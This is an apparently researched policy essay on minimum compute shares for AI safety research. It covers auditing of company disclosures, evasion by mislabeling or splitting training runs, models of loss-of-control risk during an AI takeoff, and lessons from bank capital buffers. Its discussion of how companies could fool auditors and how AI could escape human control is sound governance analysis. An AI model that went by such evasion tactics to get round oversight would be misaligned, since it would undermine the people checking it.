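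*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need notification and closer study. The results of that study would then inform what safeguards to require. Crossing such a threshold means paperwork and testing, a much smaller burden than moving 20 percentage points of research compute to safety. Even proof that companies ignore compute thresholds would therefore be weak evidence that they would ignore a step rule for the safety share.

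Companies could also avoid a compute threshold by dividing the work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into smaller ones so that the bank doesn't report it. A developer might train a model in several stages, each below the threshold and with a different cloud provider. It might also run the parts at the same time, or disguise training as ordinary use of a model.

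Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could probably detect all of these if they identified their customers and shared records of large jobs. They count the method as successful if it makes a secret training run take three years or more instead of at most 18 months, by which time the model would be out of date. That standard makes sense for a developer that rents its chips, but a company that owns its data centers would be reporting on itself, so it would need a different kind of check.

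### Auditing the share itself

A company that reports its index honestly can still misreport how much safety work it does. To check this, Larsen and Dean propose a *verified compute allocation disclosure* (VCAD), in which a company reports how it divides its compute and an outside auditor verifies the report.

The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. The company would choose these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear. Because the reports would leave no gaps in time, a company couldn't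 improve its figures by scheduling a big training run for an unmeasured week.

According to Lifland, auditors have to verify that the compute they can see is used as the company says, and that there is no other compute they can't see. A company could cheat by mislabeling work or by doing it elsewhere. Suppose it reports 17 points of its compute as safety research and 51 as capability research, a safety share of 25%. If 6 of the 17 points are really capability research, the true share is 16%. If the company instead hides an extra 6 points of capability research elsewhere, the true share is 23%. Mislabeling is therefore the bigger problem for a minimum safety share, though hidden compute is a serious problem for a limit on capability research.

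Larsen and Dean think that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. They don't specify in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of. Their proposal caps capability research as a share of all compute, so 6 percentage points of all compute is a natural interpretation. The next table compares this interpretation with two others for Larsen and Dean's ordinary and slowed companies, assuming that the whole error is capability research counted as safety research.

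| Meaning of the 6% | Error in the safety share, ordinary company | Error in the safety share, slowed company |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points of all compute | 8.8 points | 20 points |
| 6 points of research compute | 6 points | 6 points |
| 6% of the figure for capability research | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |

Under the first interpretation, the error is much larger for the slowed company because research takes only 30% of its compute, compared with 68% at the ordinary company. Auditors would therefore know a company's safety share less precisely the more it slowed down.

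To enforce a step from 5% to 25%, auditors must be able to distinguish a company that has done nothing from one that has complied. With an error of 8.8 points, a company still at 5% could appear to be as high as 13.8%, and one at 25% could appear to be as low as 16.2%, so auditors could only just distinguish them. The step has to be more than twice the error, so the smallest enforceable step at the ordinary company is between 11 and 18 points, depending on what the 6% means. Auditors could enforce a single 20-point step there, but not two 10-point steps. At the slowed company, under the first interpretation, they couldn't enforce even the 20-point step.

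If honest companies rarely understate their safety work, auditors mainly need to check for exaggeration, and the smallest step they can enforce is about half as large. The ordinary company could then have two steps of 10 points, and perhaps three of almost 7, but still not four of 5.

A linear rule is difficult to enforce at first. If audits can be off by 8.8 points, a company that stayed at 5% could claim to be following the rule until the required share reached 13.8%, three and a half months after the increase began. Averaging several audits wouldn't help, because a company that knew how to hide an 8.8-point shortfall could do it every time. In principle, auditors of a step rule would notice a failure to comply at the first audit after the trigger. But if the company's safety share can grow by only 2.5 points a month, a fair auditor would have to allow a gradual increase and would face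 the same problem.

Auditors could allow for an error of 8.8 points by requiring a measured share of 33.8% to be sure that the true share is at least 25%. An honest company would then do 8.8 points more safety work than it needed to, which would cost nearly $600 million a quarter at Anthropic's rate of spending. More accurate audits could therefore save honest companies a lot of money, which may be the best argument for getting them to help develop the method.

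Larsen and Dean want the disclosures to go into a company's SB 53 safety framework at first, and later into financial reports or some other channel with serious liability. They expect executives and boards to check their figures more carefully if they could be punished for errors. But they warn that staff could mislead the leadership, and that companies could gradually start misclassifying work without anyone intending to deceive.

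### What counts as capability work

Classifying a project differently can change the safety share as much as an audit error can. Suppose 6 of the ordinary company's 64 points of capability research go to work that also improves safety, such as training models to follow instructions more reliably. The safety share is 6% if auditors count that work as capability research and almost 15% if they count it as safety research.

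In Pakistan, people paid a lower tax rate if no more than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found unusually many people just below that threshold and unusually few just above it, which indicates that people were shifting income from one category to the other. A company required to have a safety share of 25% could likewise shift projects between categories until it reached 25%.

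Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capability work. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress considerably. The restriction should still have this effect when companies relabel or reorganize projects to get around the definition. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capability work, would meet all three. But they exclude narrow product development and narrow safety research, and they don't want to restrict outside access to models, because that access spreads power and information more widely. They would drop some of the exclusions if these caused too many disputes. They also wouldn't worry much about work that uses little compute, since misclassifying it hardly changes the total.

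Larsen and Dean define capability compute just as broadly, as any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if the same work also improves safety. This includes compute used to run experiments on algorithms, to produce training data, and to run AI inside the company that helps with either.

Both definitions are meant for limiting capability research, and they would work less well for setting a minimum safety share. Product development can be neither capability research nor safety research, so a company with 25% of its research in the "non-capability" category might be doing very little to make AI safer. A rule for the safety share needs at least three categories: capability, safety and other.

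Labeling doubtful cases as capability research also has a drawback here that it doesn't have under a 15% cap. A company would get no credit for safety research that also makes models more capable, so it might abandon a promising method of supervising AI. One solution is to report dual-purpose work separately and count a fixed fraction of it toward the safety share. The fraction would be arbitrary, but companies would know it in advance and would gain less by arguing over any single project.

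### The case for a simple threshold

A threshold is easy to state, check and protest about. "25% for safety at an index of 160" is short enough for a protest sign. Employees and journalists can compare the promise with what the company does, and a company still at 7% once the index reaches 160 can hardly claim to have kept it. Under a linear rule, protesters first have to work out what the share should be that month, and they may find that the company is at 11% when the formula requires 13%. Given the audit errors described above, nobody could be sure that the company had broken the rule.

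The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that large AI companies founded, makes another argument in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It warns that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc, which makes it harder to weigh benefits against risks. This is a good reason to have a written rule, but that rule could be a formula. "Half a percentage point for each index point above 160" leaves a company no more discretion than a threshold does.

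The company could also publish the required share next to the actual one, which would make violations of a linear rule easier to protest. A headline such as "required 20%, actual 9%" is as damaging as a missed threshold. This would work only for large gaps, which are the ones that matter most.

OpenAI's best-known safety commitment was a simple percentage, with no index, threshold or formula. In July 2023 the company announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured to date.

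In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

The promise was also less clear than it seemed. According to Fortune's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had in July 2023 and kept buying chips after that, so it could have fulfilled the promise while safety's share of its compute fell. If its compute had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been about 7% of the total a year later and about 2% after two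 years.

The simple number helped people protest, because everyone could understand that OpenAI had promised 20% and apparently delivered much less. People still cite the pledge for that reason. But the protest came after ten months, when the team no longer existed, and it depended on people who were willing to talk to a reporter. OpenAI published no figures that outsiders could have used to check the promise sooner. Disclosures every two weeks, even with an error of several points, would probably have revealed a gap that large within the first few months, and they would have worked just as well if OpenAI had promised to follow a formula instead of a fixed percentage.

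## What models of compute allocation say about timing and steps

OpenAI's Superalignment team never found out whether its promised compute would arrive early, late or evenly over four years. This timing can matter a great deal. In Gan's model of how an AI company divides its compute, the best schedules give safety a large share at first and cut it later. The rules described so far instead raise the safety share as danger gets closer.

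### How the model works

The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at nearly everything. One company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, so even a constant share provides a growing amount of compute.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed, and stronger models also do research faster. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Its rate per month is

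[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Both rise with capability. S is the company's stock of safety knowledge, which scales down all later danger, so that adding 0.69 to S halves that danger.

Each month, safety research adds 0.086 × y(s) to the stock, where

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/5%)

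and s is safety's share of all compute, not just research compute. Half of the learning at a 5% share needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns. At 5%, y is 1 and a month's work removes about 8% of all later danger. Doubling the share to 10% raises y only to 1.21, and giving safety all the compute would raise it only to 2.7.

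In the baseline, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% (about 9% of research compute) and customers 45%. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not as estimates. Gan chose the 0.086 to match another judgment, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%.

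A regulator then looks for the allocation with the lowest risk, subject to two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

### What each extra step buys

Gan compared constant shares with rules that change the shares once, at a capability milestone, and with rules that set separate shares for each of six or twelve segments of the capability scale. In the middle columns of the table, all the extra safety compute is taken from serving customers. In the last column, the company can also cut capability research, and customers can never use more than 45% of compute.

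| Rule | Risk of catastrophe | Gain over the row above | Risk if research can also be cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75.0% | | 75.0% |
| Constant shares | 57.7% | 17.3 points | 54.8% |
| One switch | 52.1% | 5.5 points | 51.1% |
| Six segments | 51.1% | 1.0 point | 50.3% |
| Twelve segments | 51.0% | 0.1 points | 50.1% |

The best constant rule gives safety 14.8% of all compute, or 23% of research compute. The best rule with one switch starts safety at 25.8% of all compute and drops it to 5%, the lowest share Gan allows, when capability reaches 0.3. Because progress is slow at first, that doesn't happen until about month 12 of 18. The twelve-segment rule starts safety at more than a third of all compute and lowers it to 5% by month 15.

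A single switch captures 83% of the twelve-segment rule's gain over a constant share, and six segments capture 98%. Going to 24 segments changes the risk by at most 0.06 points, so a smooth schedule would add almost nothing. The date of the switch doesn't have to be exact either, since switching around month 10 or month 14 raises the risk by less than a point.

Getting the order wrong is much worse. Suppose the company kept the safety share at 5% until month 12, then raised it to about 21%, at the same total cost to customers as the best one-switch rule. By the model's equations, the risk would be about 69%, compared with 58% for a constant share.

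These comparisons leave out measurement error and evasion. Gan's regulator knows the capability level exactly and sees how the company uses its compute, and the company has no aims of its own. False readings therefore can't trigger a switch, and the company can't hold its index at 159 to avoid a threshold at 160. The results show that a few steps do about as well as many when information is perfect, but they don't show whether a step rule or a continuous rule copes better with noise or strategic behavior. Gan's model also lets the safety share jump immediately to 25.8%, which a company with a limited absorption rate couldn't do.

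In a separate exercise, the regulator must choose a constant share before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tried 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, committing in advance raised the risk by at most 0.15 points compared with the best constant share for that version. In the other three, where it does, the increase reached 5.9 points. Such work makes better models arrive sooner, which leaves room in the customers' budget for more safety research than the regulator had planned.

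The risk can be high even when the losses are small. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen share lowers the risk from 98% to 97%. If it is one and a half times as productive, the same share lowers the risk from 51% to 31%. The regulator loses little by not knowing the productivity because nearly the same share is the best feasible one in either case.

### Why early spending does better

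Safety knowledge protects against all the danger that comes after it, so the same discovery is worth more in month 1 than in month 17. But this difference in value explains little of what happens in the first year, because at full speed 88% of the danger still lies ahead in month 12, and knowledge gained then is almost as valuable as knowledge gained at the start.

In the first year, the growing value of compute to customers matters more. By month 12 the company has four times as many chips and better models, and by Gan's formula each point of compute is worth about 2.7 times as much to customers as at the start. A given safety share still produces no more knowledge than before, because y depends on the share and not on the number of chips. The same safety research therefore takes the least value away from customers at the beginning.

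That is a questionable assumption, since four times as many chips should allow more experiments. In an appendix, Gan lets the part of learning that uses compute grow with the square root of total compute. The growth in chips then no longer favors early spending. The ratio of safety compute to customer compute would fall by roughly 60% in the first year instead of 90%.

The result also depends on how customers value services. Gan's baseline assumes that this value grows with the square root of compute, so doubling total compute makes a given share worth 41% more to them. If the value were logarithmic, a given share would be worth the same regardless of total compute. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for AI services that imply a value close to logarithmic, although demand may respond more to price in the long run. By Gan's formula for the logarithmic case, the safety-to-customer ratio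 would fall by less than a fifth in the first year, so the best schedule would be nearly flat for that year, with most of the decline near the end.

In growth models of existential risk, safety's share rises instead. As Gan describes them, a 2016 model by Charles Jones divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, and a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner divides scientists between producing consumption and improving safety technology. In both, if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, society moves resources toward safety as it gets richer. This is because people who already have plenty gain little from consuming more but would lose everything in a catastrophe.

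Gan's regulator has no such reason to wait, because the limit on lost services gives each unit of service value the same weight at every date. The danger in Gan's baseline also ends with the takeoff, perhaps because an expert-level AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Safety work done in the last month of the takeoff therefore protects almost nothing. If the danger continues afterward, late work is worth more, but Gan finds that this only slows the decline in safety spending relative to customer use.

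Gan's version seems closer to the problem of a company facing an 18-month takeoff than a model of society getting richer does. But it starts only when AI can fully automate software engineering. A company could raise its safety share before then, in steps or continuously, and still follow Gan's advice to enter the takeoff with a high share. The advice is a reason against a step rule that hasn't been triggered, or a continuous rule that has barely begun to raise the share, when the takeoff starts.

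### When waiting pays

The best reason to delay some safety research is Amodei's argument that stronger models make it more productive. Gan calculates that the safety-to-customer ratio would rise during the takeoff only if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5% a month. If productivity depends on capability, it must more than triple over the takeoff.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines the timing of a 12-month pause in capability research. For a short pause, the saving in danger per month is

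(knowledge gained per month × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still.

At the start, with safety at its usual 5%, the saving is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The 1.386 is the total danger, which corresponds to a 75% risk. The saving turns negative around month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and there is little future danger left to prevent.

The next table also allows for the possibility that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and that half of the early knowledge stops being useful as models change. During the pause, the compute used for capability research goes to safety research.

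| Productivity at the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both complications apply, and even then it lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. Both are plausible given Wen and colleagues' experience with small and production-scale models. But a company that isn't sure should probably start early, because starting too early does little harm in these examples. The loss of knowledge does more harm than bad timing. It raises the risk that remains after an immediate pause from 15% to about 30%, so a company should favor early work that is likely to remain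 useful, such as better tests.

### Which compute to take

Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. In Gan's baseline, each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months. That gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so taking a point from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers. But the delay makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when the takeoff ends.

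If customers could use all those chips, finishing early would be very valuable to them, and Gan finds that taking the safety compute from their current services would lose less value than taking it from capability research. If they couldn't use any, taking it from capability research would lose less. The two options are equal when customers can use 63.5% of the chips after the takeoff.

If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, it becomes the better source of extra safety compute however many chips customers can use, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's securities filing that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That share includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.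 If it is above 64%, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research.

Where the safety compute comes from matters more when the safety effort is larger. With the 11.5% limit on lost services, the option to cut capability research lowers the risk under the twelve-segment rule by less than a point. With a 69% limit, it lowers the risk by 9 to 16 points, because customers have little compute left by then and taking more from them causes a large loss of services.

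### Fixing the shares or fixing the danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that if a company sets its compute shares in advance, the dates of future capabilities are known, but the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If a rule instead limits how much danger the company may cause each month, the company slows down when it reaches that ceiling, and nobody knows how long the delay will last.

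In Gan's example, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Keeping to it delays the takeoff by 12 months if safety research is as productive as in the baseline, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive. A rival could easily catch up during such a delay.

Fixed shares take effect on schedule, but they can increase risk. Gan tests a rule that gives safety 25% of compute and capability research 7.7%, and finds that it delays the takeoff by 12 months. If safety research accomplishes nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models.

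Gan also compared the rules across ten versions of the safety technology. The fixed shares lowered the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranged from lowering it by 74 points to raising it by 24. One reason is that the baseline company, at full speed, doesn't reach the ceiling until month 13. A rule that raised the safety share based on current danger would also act late, while a capability index could trigger the increase much earlier.

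A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. Gan shows that no rule can guarantee both if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as in the baseline. If it is 69% as productive, one extreme schedule meets both limits. The company gives all its compute to safety for a year, then follows its original capability path a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it, and safety gets the rest. The risk falls to 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months.

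### Speed limits and rivals

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, explains why an adaptive limit can work even though a regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates. At each date, the regulator sets the limit at how far it would advance the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows. The company can go slower without a penalty.

The company in the model gains more from success than society does, or loses less from failure, so it is normally more eager to proceed than society is. If it stops short of the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. The limit therefore works at least as well as direct control by a regulator who has only public information. The result also holds if waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe.

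The theorem allows the limit to change abruptly, so the regulator can stop further scaling at once if an experiment reveals a serious danger. Although the theorem is about scaling, a minimum safety share could work in a similar way, since a company that saw danger before it showed up in the index would be free to exceed the minimum.

Competition between companies limits how much a safety share can reduce risk by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model to three companies racing for a commercial prize. Requiring each company to devote 25% of all its compute to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. A common limit on capability research that serves the companies' joint interest lowers the risk to 4%, but lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69.

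In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would voluntarily slow AI development. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of a company's maximum development speed. If the leading company's capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Each company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

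The outcome depends on the effective rate of disaster, λ, when both companies race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing along the threshold.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself and constant racing can't.
- Between those values, either can sustain itself.

With g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When λ is 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that never does earns 0.340 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it keeps racing.

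Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If the disaster rate is the same at any distance above the threshold, raising g to ¾ lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5. Constant racing could then no longer sustain itself at 0.9. A larger safety share might have this effect if it sped up safety progress, although the companies in the model can't change g. Restraint also has to begin before the gap gets too wide. When safety is far behind, the companies would lose so much by waiting for it to catch up that they prefer to race.

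Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see each other's models only after a delay. In the middle range, if the disaster rate can't rise too high, pacing survives only when the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a company that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead before its rival notices. A rival that watched only public releases would notice late, because a company's best internal model can be well ahead of its public ones.

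## How banking regulators handled the same choice

Banking regulators use a rule of this kind, in which a continuous formula guides the decision but people make it. The *countercyclical capital buffer* is extra capital that banks must build up while lending is booming. Capital is money from a bank's shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, wanted banks to have enough capital to keep lending during the next one. Countries phased the buffer in from January 2016, and it took full effect in January 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee guiding principles for operationalisation of sectoral countercyclical capital buffers* (2019).

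### The formula and the people who apply it

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) starts from the ratio of credit to GDP, where credit means all borrowing by households and non-financial companies. The national authority subtracts the ratio's long-term trend from the current ratio to get the *credit gap*. If the ratio is 140% and the trend is 134%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

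The trend comes from a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method of drawing a smooth line through data. It chooses the line that minimizes

(sum of squared distances from the data) + λ × (sum of squared changes in the line's slope).

A larger λ gives a straighter line. The committee sets λ at 400,000, on the assumption that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles. The filter uses only data up to the date in question.

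For gaps between 2 and 10, the guide is a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8.

The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 and stays at 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap is above 10. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A gap of 6, halfway between the two thresholds, gives a buffer of 1.25%. Under European Union law, authorities set the buffer in multiples of 0.25 percentage points, so in practice it rises in ten small steps rather than in a straight line.

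Banks normally get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in required capital, while a cut takes effect immediately. Regulators chose this difference because a bank that has to find more capital in the middle of a crisis may stop lending instead.

Authorities must calculate and publish the guide, but they can set a different buffer if they explain why. In Lifland's terms this is quasi-conditional, with the addition of a published formula. The committee had good reason to leave room for judgment. For example, the ratio rises when GDP falls, even if nobody has borrowed more.

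### How the guide did on past crises

Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, tested possible indicators on 49 banking crises in 36 countries. They counted a warning as correct if a crisis followed within three years. For each indicator, they took the thresholds that caught at least two thirds of the crises and chose the one with the fewest false alarms per crisis caught. The credit gap did best, while GDP growth and bank profits did badly, partly because they look much the same before a crisis as in other good years.

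The next table gives the credit gap's results for the 36 crises with enough data.

| Gap that triggers a warning | Crises caught | False alarms, as a share of non-crisis periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% |
| 4 | 83% | 29% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% |
| 8 | 69% | 16% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% |

The linear guide uses every row of this table, whereas a step rule uses only one. The guide sets a small buffer when the warning is weak and the full buffer only when the warning is fairly reliable. The committee chose 2 as the starting point so that banks would begin building capital two to three years before a major crisis but not in normal times. It chose 10 as the end point so that the buffer would be full before crises like Japan's in the 1990s.

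Britain's figures before 2007 show how tight the timing could be. The gap first passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004, when the formula gives a buffer of about 0.25%. The formula gives 1.3% for the first quarter of 2006, 2.4% for the second and the full 2.5% for the third. The crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. If the figures took three months to publish and banks then had a year's notice, the requirement in force in August 2007 would have been 1.3%, about half the full buffer. With the same delays, a step rule requiring 2.5% once the gap reached 2 would have had the whole buffer in place by the end of 2005, but across all the countries that threshold gives false alarms 38% of the time.

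*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) repeated the test with newer data. A threshold of 9 caught 80% of 30 crises. The paper also measured the area under each indicator's receiver operating characteristic, which is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. The credit gap scored between 0.75 and 0.81 at every warning time from one quarter to three years. The *debt service ratio*, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, scored 0.84 one quarter ahead but only 0.69 three years ahead. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2013) had found the same pattern. So although the debt service ratio is the most accurate indicator just before a crisis, it is the wrong one for a rule that needs a year or more to take effect.

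Aldasoro and colleagues cut the false alarms per crisis caught by about a fifth by adding a requirement that property prices had been high at some point in the previous three years. The improvement depended on this look-back period. Property prices usually turn down before a crisis, so a rule that required both indicators to be high at once would have switched off near the end of the boom. A company that requires two indicators to be high before it raises its safety share could use a similar look-back period if one of them tends to peak early.

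The credit gap also misses dangers from abroad. Germany's gap averaged about −11 in the year before its 2007 crisis, because German banks took their losses on foreign loans and securities. A company that watched only its own models would similarly miss a danger from a rival's models.

### The dispute over real-time data

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US gap as officials would have seen it at the time with the gap calculated later from the full data. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They came mainly from changes in the estimated trend, which is least reliable at the end of the data, and little from changes to the credit and GDP figures. If credit keeps growing quickly, the filter used to estimate the trend later counts more of the earlier growth as trend, so a gap that looked like a boom shrinks.

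Edge and Meisenzahl tried several ways of drawing the trend. With each, when the real-time gap was in its top tenth, the final gap was in its own top tenth at most 40% of the time. Under many of the methods, regulators would have required buffers between 2001 and 2003 that the final figures didn't justify. If regulators had required 2 more percentage points of capital in mid-2003, and banks had wanted another point as a cushion, the banks would have been $67 billion short. Edge and Meisenzahl cite an estimate that each missing dollar of capital reduces lending by $1.86, which implies that lending would have fallen by about $125 billion during a weak recovery.

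Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis replied in 2014, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, that many criticisms of the gap had merit but some misunderstood its purpose. A regulator needs the gap to warn of crises, and it can do that even if it differs from the figure that can only be calculated years later. The tests on past crises used only the data up to each date, so their hit rates and false alarms already reflect the errors in the trend.

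The American case supports both sides. In the Basel Committee's figures, the US gap averaged about 9 in the fifth year before the 2007 crisis, roughly when Edge and Meisenzahl count a false alarm, and never fell below about 7 after that. An authority following the formula would have slowed lending in 2003, but it would also have had a large buffer in place when the crisis came.

More recent work has found more faults in the filter. Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, show that the gap is almost the same as the change in the credit ratio over the past four years, which requires no filter to calculate. *On Adjusting the One‐Sided Hodrick–Prescott Filter* (2026) finds that the real-time version of the filter shrinks all fluctuations, including those it is meant to pick out. This matters more for a linear guide than for a ranking of countries, because under a linear guide a gap that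 is too small gives a buffer that is too small.

### What authorities did with it

National authorities often departed from the guide, in both directions. The gaps in the next table are Aldasoro and colleagues' figures for June 2017.

| Place | Credit gap | Buffer by the formula | Buffer in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 30.7 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| China | 16.7 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Japan | 7.6 | 1.75% | 0% |
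| Norway | −1.0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| Sweden | −11.2 | 0% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | −17.7 | 0% | 0%, with 0.5% announced |

Only Hong Kong was following the formula, since 1.25% was the most the phase-in allowed that year. The British gap was so low because very fast credit growth before 2008 had pulled up the trend. The Bank of England thought a gap measured against that trend was a poor guide to current risks, and it raised the buffer anyway. Its first increase was delayed, though. The Bank announced one in March 2016, cancelled it in July after the vote to leave the European Union, and announced it again in June 2017, to take effect a year later.

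The pandemic was the buffer's first worldwide test. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero and cancelled an increase to 2% that was due in December. Sweden went from 2.5% to zero, Norway from 2.5% to 1% and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%. None of them waited for the credit gap to fall. Waiting could have delayed the cuts, because shrinking GDP pushed up the ratio of credit to GDP in many countries. Drehmann and colleagues had warned that the gap is a poor guide to when to release the buffer, since it stays high for a year or two after a crisis begins.

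The Bank of England estimated that its cut would let banks lend businesses up to £190 billion more. The effect of the cuts is hard to measure because governments were also guaranteeing loans and paying wages. The United States, Japan, Italy and Spain had never raised their buffers above zero, so they had nothing to release.

### A buffer for ordinary times

Since then many authorities have adopted a *positive neutral rate*, a buffer that banks hold even when no indicator signals danger. The Bank of England had already said in 2016 that it expected to keep the buffer at around 1% when risks were neither high nor low, and it raised that figure to 2% in December 2019. The Basel Committee endorsed the idea as a voluntary option in October 2022.

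The pandemic provided the main argument. A virus caused the crisis, so no measure of credit could have predicted it a year ahead. Banks were also reluctant to use their other buffers, even though the rules allowed it, so capital that an authority could formally release became more valuable. Authorities had learned from the years before 2020 that if they waited until they were sure of a boom, they might have too little time to build the buffer. Starting with a buffer of 1% or 2% leaves less to add, and banks can raise the money in good times, when it is cheap.

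The drawback is that banks hold extra capital in years when they turn out not to need it, which can make loans slightly more expensive. When the Bank of England raised its neutral rate, regulators planned to offset part of the cost by lowering other requirements.

Australia has had a standard buffer rate of 1% since January 2023, and the Netherlands has had a rate of 2% since May 2024. Spain, which had no buffer to release in 2020, required 0.5% from October 2025 and planned 1% for October 2026. Portugal's rate of 0.75% took effect in January 2026. The Bank of England kept its buffer rate at 2% in December 2025. The same month, the European Central Bank proposed merging Europe's capital buffers into two, one of which authorities could release in a crisis.

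These authorities did the equivalent of raising the floor in a safety-share rule. They can still add more when indicators rise, but the first part of the increase no longer depends on them.

### What carries over to the safety share

A higher floor would help an AI company for the same reason. If the company in the running example held a safety share of 15% in ordinary times, it would need four months instead of eight to reach 25%, and its latest safe trigger would move from 160 to 180. If the index grew twice as fast as expected, the latest safe trigger would be 160, compared with 120 without the higher floor. At Anthropic's rate of spending, with research taking two thirds of compute, the extra 10 points would cost nearly $670 million a quarter. That is expensive insurance, but the money would also fund safety research, whereas idle bank capital mainly provides protection.

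Discretion let regulators in Britain and Norway require extra capital when the formula gave zero, but it also let those in China and Japan require none when the formula gave a positive figure. An AI company would have stronger commercial reasons than a regulator to explain away a high reading. One reasonable rule would let the company set its safety share above the formula's figure at any time but require an outside body's approval to set it lower.

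The Basel rules also partly address the problem of rivals. When one country raises its buffer, other countries make their own banks hold the same buffer against loans in that country, up to 2.5%, so foreign banks can't undercut local ones by escaping the requirement. A country could similarly apply a minimum safety share to every AI company that sells there, wherever the company does its research, although it would need some way to check research abroad.

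Drehmann and colleagues used 49 crises to choose the credit gap and its thresholds, and a threshold of 10 still misses a third of crises, whereas an AI company has no past cases from which to choose an indicator or thresholds. Banks also have much less influence over their indicator than AI companies have over theirs, because the credit ratio covers a whole economy and one bank can hardly move it.

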